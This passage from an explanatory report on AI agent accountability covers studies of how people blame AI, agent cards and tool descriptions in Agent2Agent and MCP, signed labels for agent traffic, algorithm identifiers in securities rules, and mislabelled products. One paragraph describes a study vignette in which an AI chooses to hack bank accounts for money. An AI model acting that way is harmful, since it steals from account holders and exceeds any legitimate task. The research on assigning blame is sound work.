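The descriptions also differed in how long the managers had worked with the system, not only in its name. They had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and people may check a new tool more carefully. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and accuracy didn't fall in that group, so the difference in time is probably not the whole explanation.

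Blame depends more clearly on what people believe a system chose for itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. Its versions of the scenario differed in who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the hacking, and about 50 people per version rated blame from 0 to 100.

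| Who chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

People shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, but shifted no more when it also set the goal. In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model and an agentic part, and people judged the agentic part more of a cause. A supplier could therefore benefit from describing its product as highly autonomous.

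An AI system can't pay damages, so legal fault for the harm it causes has to fall on someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 people act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that an AI can't legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed the system. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim and says "our agent made a mistake" might lead some people to blame the customer.

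### Agent cards and tool lists

Programs also need information about the programs they deal with. Google published Agent2Agent in April 2025 as an open protocol for communication between agents from different companies. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a small file that other programs can read before they send it work. In outline, a card for the insurer's document reader might look like this:

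```
name:          Claims document reader
description:   Extracts details from travel insurance claims
version:       2.1
provider:      the insurer's name
skills:        "Read claim": returns name, policy number,
               date of illness and amount
accepts:       PDF files
returns:       structured data
security:      access token required
```

The card lists what another program can request, in which format, and how to log in. It need not describe how the work is done. Agent2Agent is designed to let agents cooperate without sharing their memory, internal reasoning or tools. The card above doesn't show whether a language model reads the letters, how often it misreads them, or what else the program can do. An ordinary text-extraction script could have the same card. The provider may also not be the party the agent works for, since one supplier may run it for a dozen insurers. The protocol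 allows extensions, so a company could add these facts, but other programs would have to be programmed to find them.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools. A server lists each tool with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts, and the harness puts this list into the model's context. The server can add hints, for example that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. Under the specification, programs should not rely on these hints unless they come from a trusted server.

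A tool called "check date" might compare two numbers, or it might start another agent that searches the web for ten minutes. The calling agent receives a result either way. The same component can therefore appear as an agent through one protocol and as a tool through another.

### Labelled requests and identifiers

Many of the systems that agents deal with use neither protocol. A hospital's website, for instance, just receives a request for a page. Chan (2025), in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, proposes labeling agents' web requests, which could be as simple as adding the line "AI_generated: True". Chan argues that the EU AI Act probably requires this already, because Article 50 also makes providers mark synthetic output and an agent's actions are a kind of output.

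The label could also contain an identifier for the provider and a pseudonymous tag for the user. If an agent broke a website's rules, the website's operator could report both to the provider, which could then stop that user without revealing their identity to the operator.

Anyone could write such a label, so Chan wants providers to sign it. A provider creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who issued the label and that nobody has altered it since. Without a signature, an attacker could discredit a real person by marking their messages as AI-generated.

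A signature doesn't stop someone from deleting the label. Chan suggests that recipients could refuse requests without a label, much as people may decline calls from unknown numbers. A website might also receive the label and never show it to its users. And if most online activity comes from AI, knowing that a request does too will be of little use. Chan suggests that knowing whose system sent it would then help more, and gives the example of a video call from an agent that a known contact controls.

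### How securities rules identify algorithms

Securities regulators faced a similar problem before language-model agents existed. Since January 2018, EU rules have required an investment firm's trade reports to identify the person or computer algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out. The firm must give each distinct set of program code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

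These rules apply regardless of how the algorithm works. A one-line rule that sells at a certain price needs a code, and so does a neural network or a language-model agent that makes the same decision. The regulator can ask the firm about a trade without first deciding what an agent is.

An insurer could add such codes to its record of each claim, with separate entries for the person or program that supplied the date, the one that accepted the form and the one that released the payment. When several people or algorithms help carry out a trade, the securities rules require the firm to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set in advance. If the insurer made only one entry for claim A, it might name only the payment program, which played no part in the mistake.

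These rules may not work well when a supplier replaces the language model behind an agent, because the agent may then read dates differently even though the insurer's own code has not changed. The identifier should therefore change whenever the model does.

### False and inflated labels

Labels can also be wrong, sometimes deliberately. The research firm Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for selling older products, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as agents. A buyer who believes the label may pay for flexibility the product lacks, or set up approval steps for choices it never makes.

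A company might also avoid the word "agent". If customers prefer an "algorithm" to a "chatbot", as Chacon and colleagues found, the company has a reason to call its agent an algorithm. This mislabelling is probably more dangerous, because the buyer may expect fixed behaviour and skip the tests that an agent needs.

Some supposedly automated work is done by people. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app nate with fraud, alleging that workers manually completed purchases that investors believed AI was making. If an insurer's system were falsely labelled in the same way, strangers would also be reading customers' medical letters.

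Other labels are accurate but describe something other than the technology. According to Wiles and colleagues, an "AI employee" is often the same technology as an agent that a person operates, but the company has given it a formal role. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends more operational language, partly because human-like terms can draw attention away from developers and the organisations that use their systems.

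A supplier's signed statement can still be false, but a buyer can ask for the log of a few runs on documents the buyer chooses. If the model's output selects each tool and the order of the tools changes with the documents, the product is probably an agent.

### What a label should contain

A useful label would give four facts: the component's type, its *principal* (here, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts), its permissions and its tested limits. For the document reader, it might contain these entries:

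| Fact | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Language-model agent, with the model's name and version | Expect outputs to vary, and repeat the tests when the model changes |
| Principal | The insurer, with a named contact | Know whose authority the agent has and where to complain |
| Permissions | Reads claim documents and fills in forms, but can't pay or send email | Refuse any other request |
| Tested limits | Date of the last test, 1,000 letters with dates in words, no errors, and no test of dates in figures | Stop cases that the test didn't cover |

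Different recipients need different entries. A hospital clerk who receives a question mainly needs to know the principal. An engineer planning checks needs to know the type, because a fixed program repeats its mistakes and an agent may not. The permissions are the easiest entry to verify if the insurer's software enforces them and generates the entry from its own settings. Tested limits are the hardest to verify, because the supplier usually runs the tests and has a reason to choose easy ones.

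Specific warnings changed people's behaviour very little in the sycophancy experiment, so the insurer shouldn't expect much from a label that its staff only read. A label that its software acts on could help more. If the payment program had held every form whose date fell outside the document reader's tested limits, it would have held claim A until somebody looked at the hospital's "02/03".
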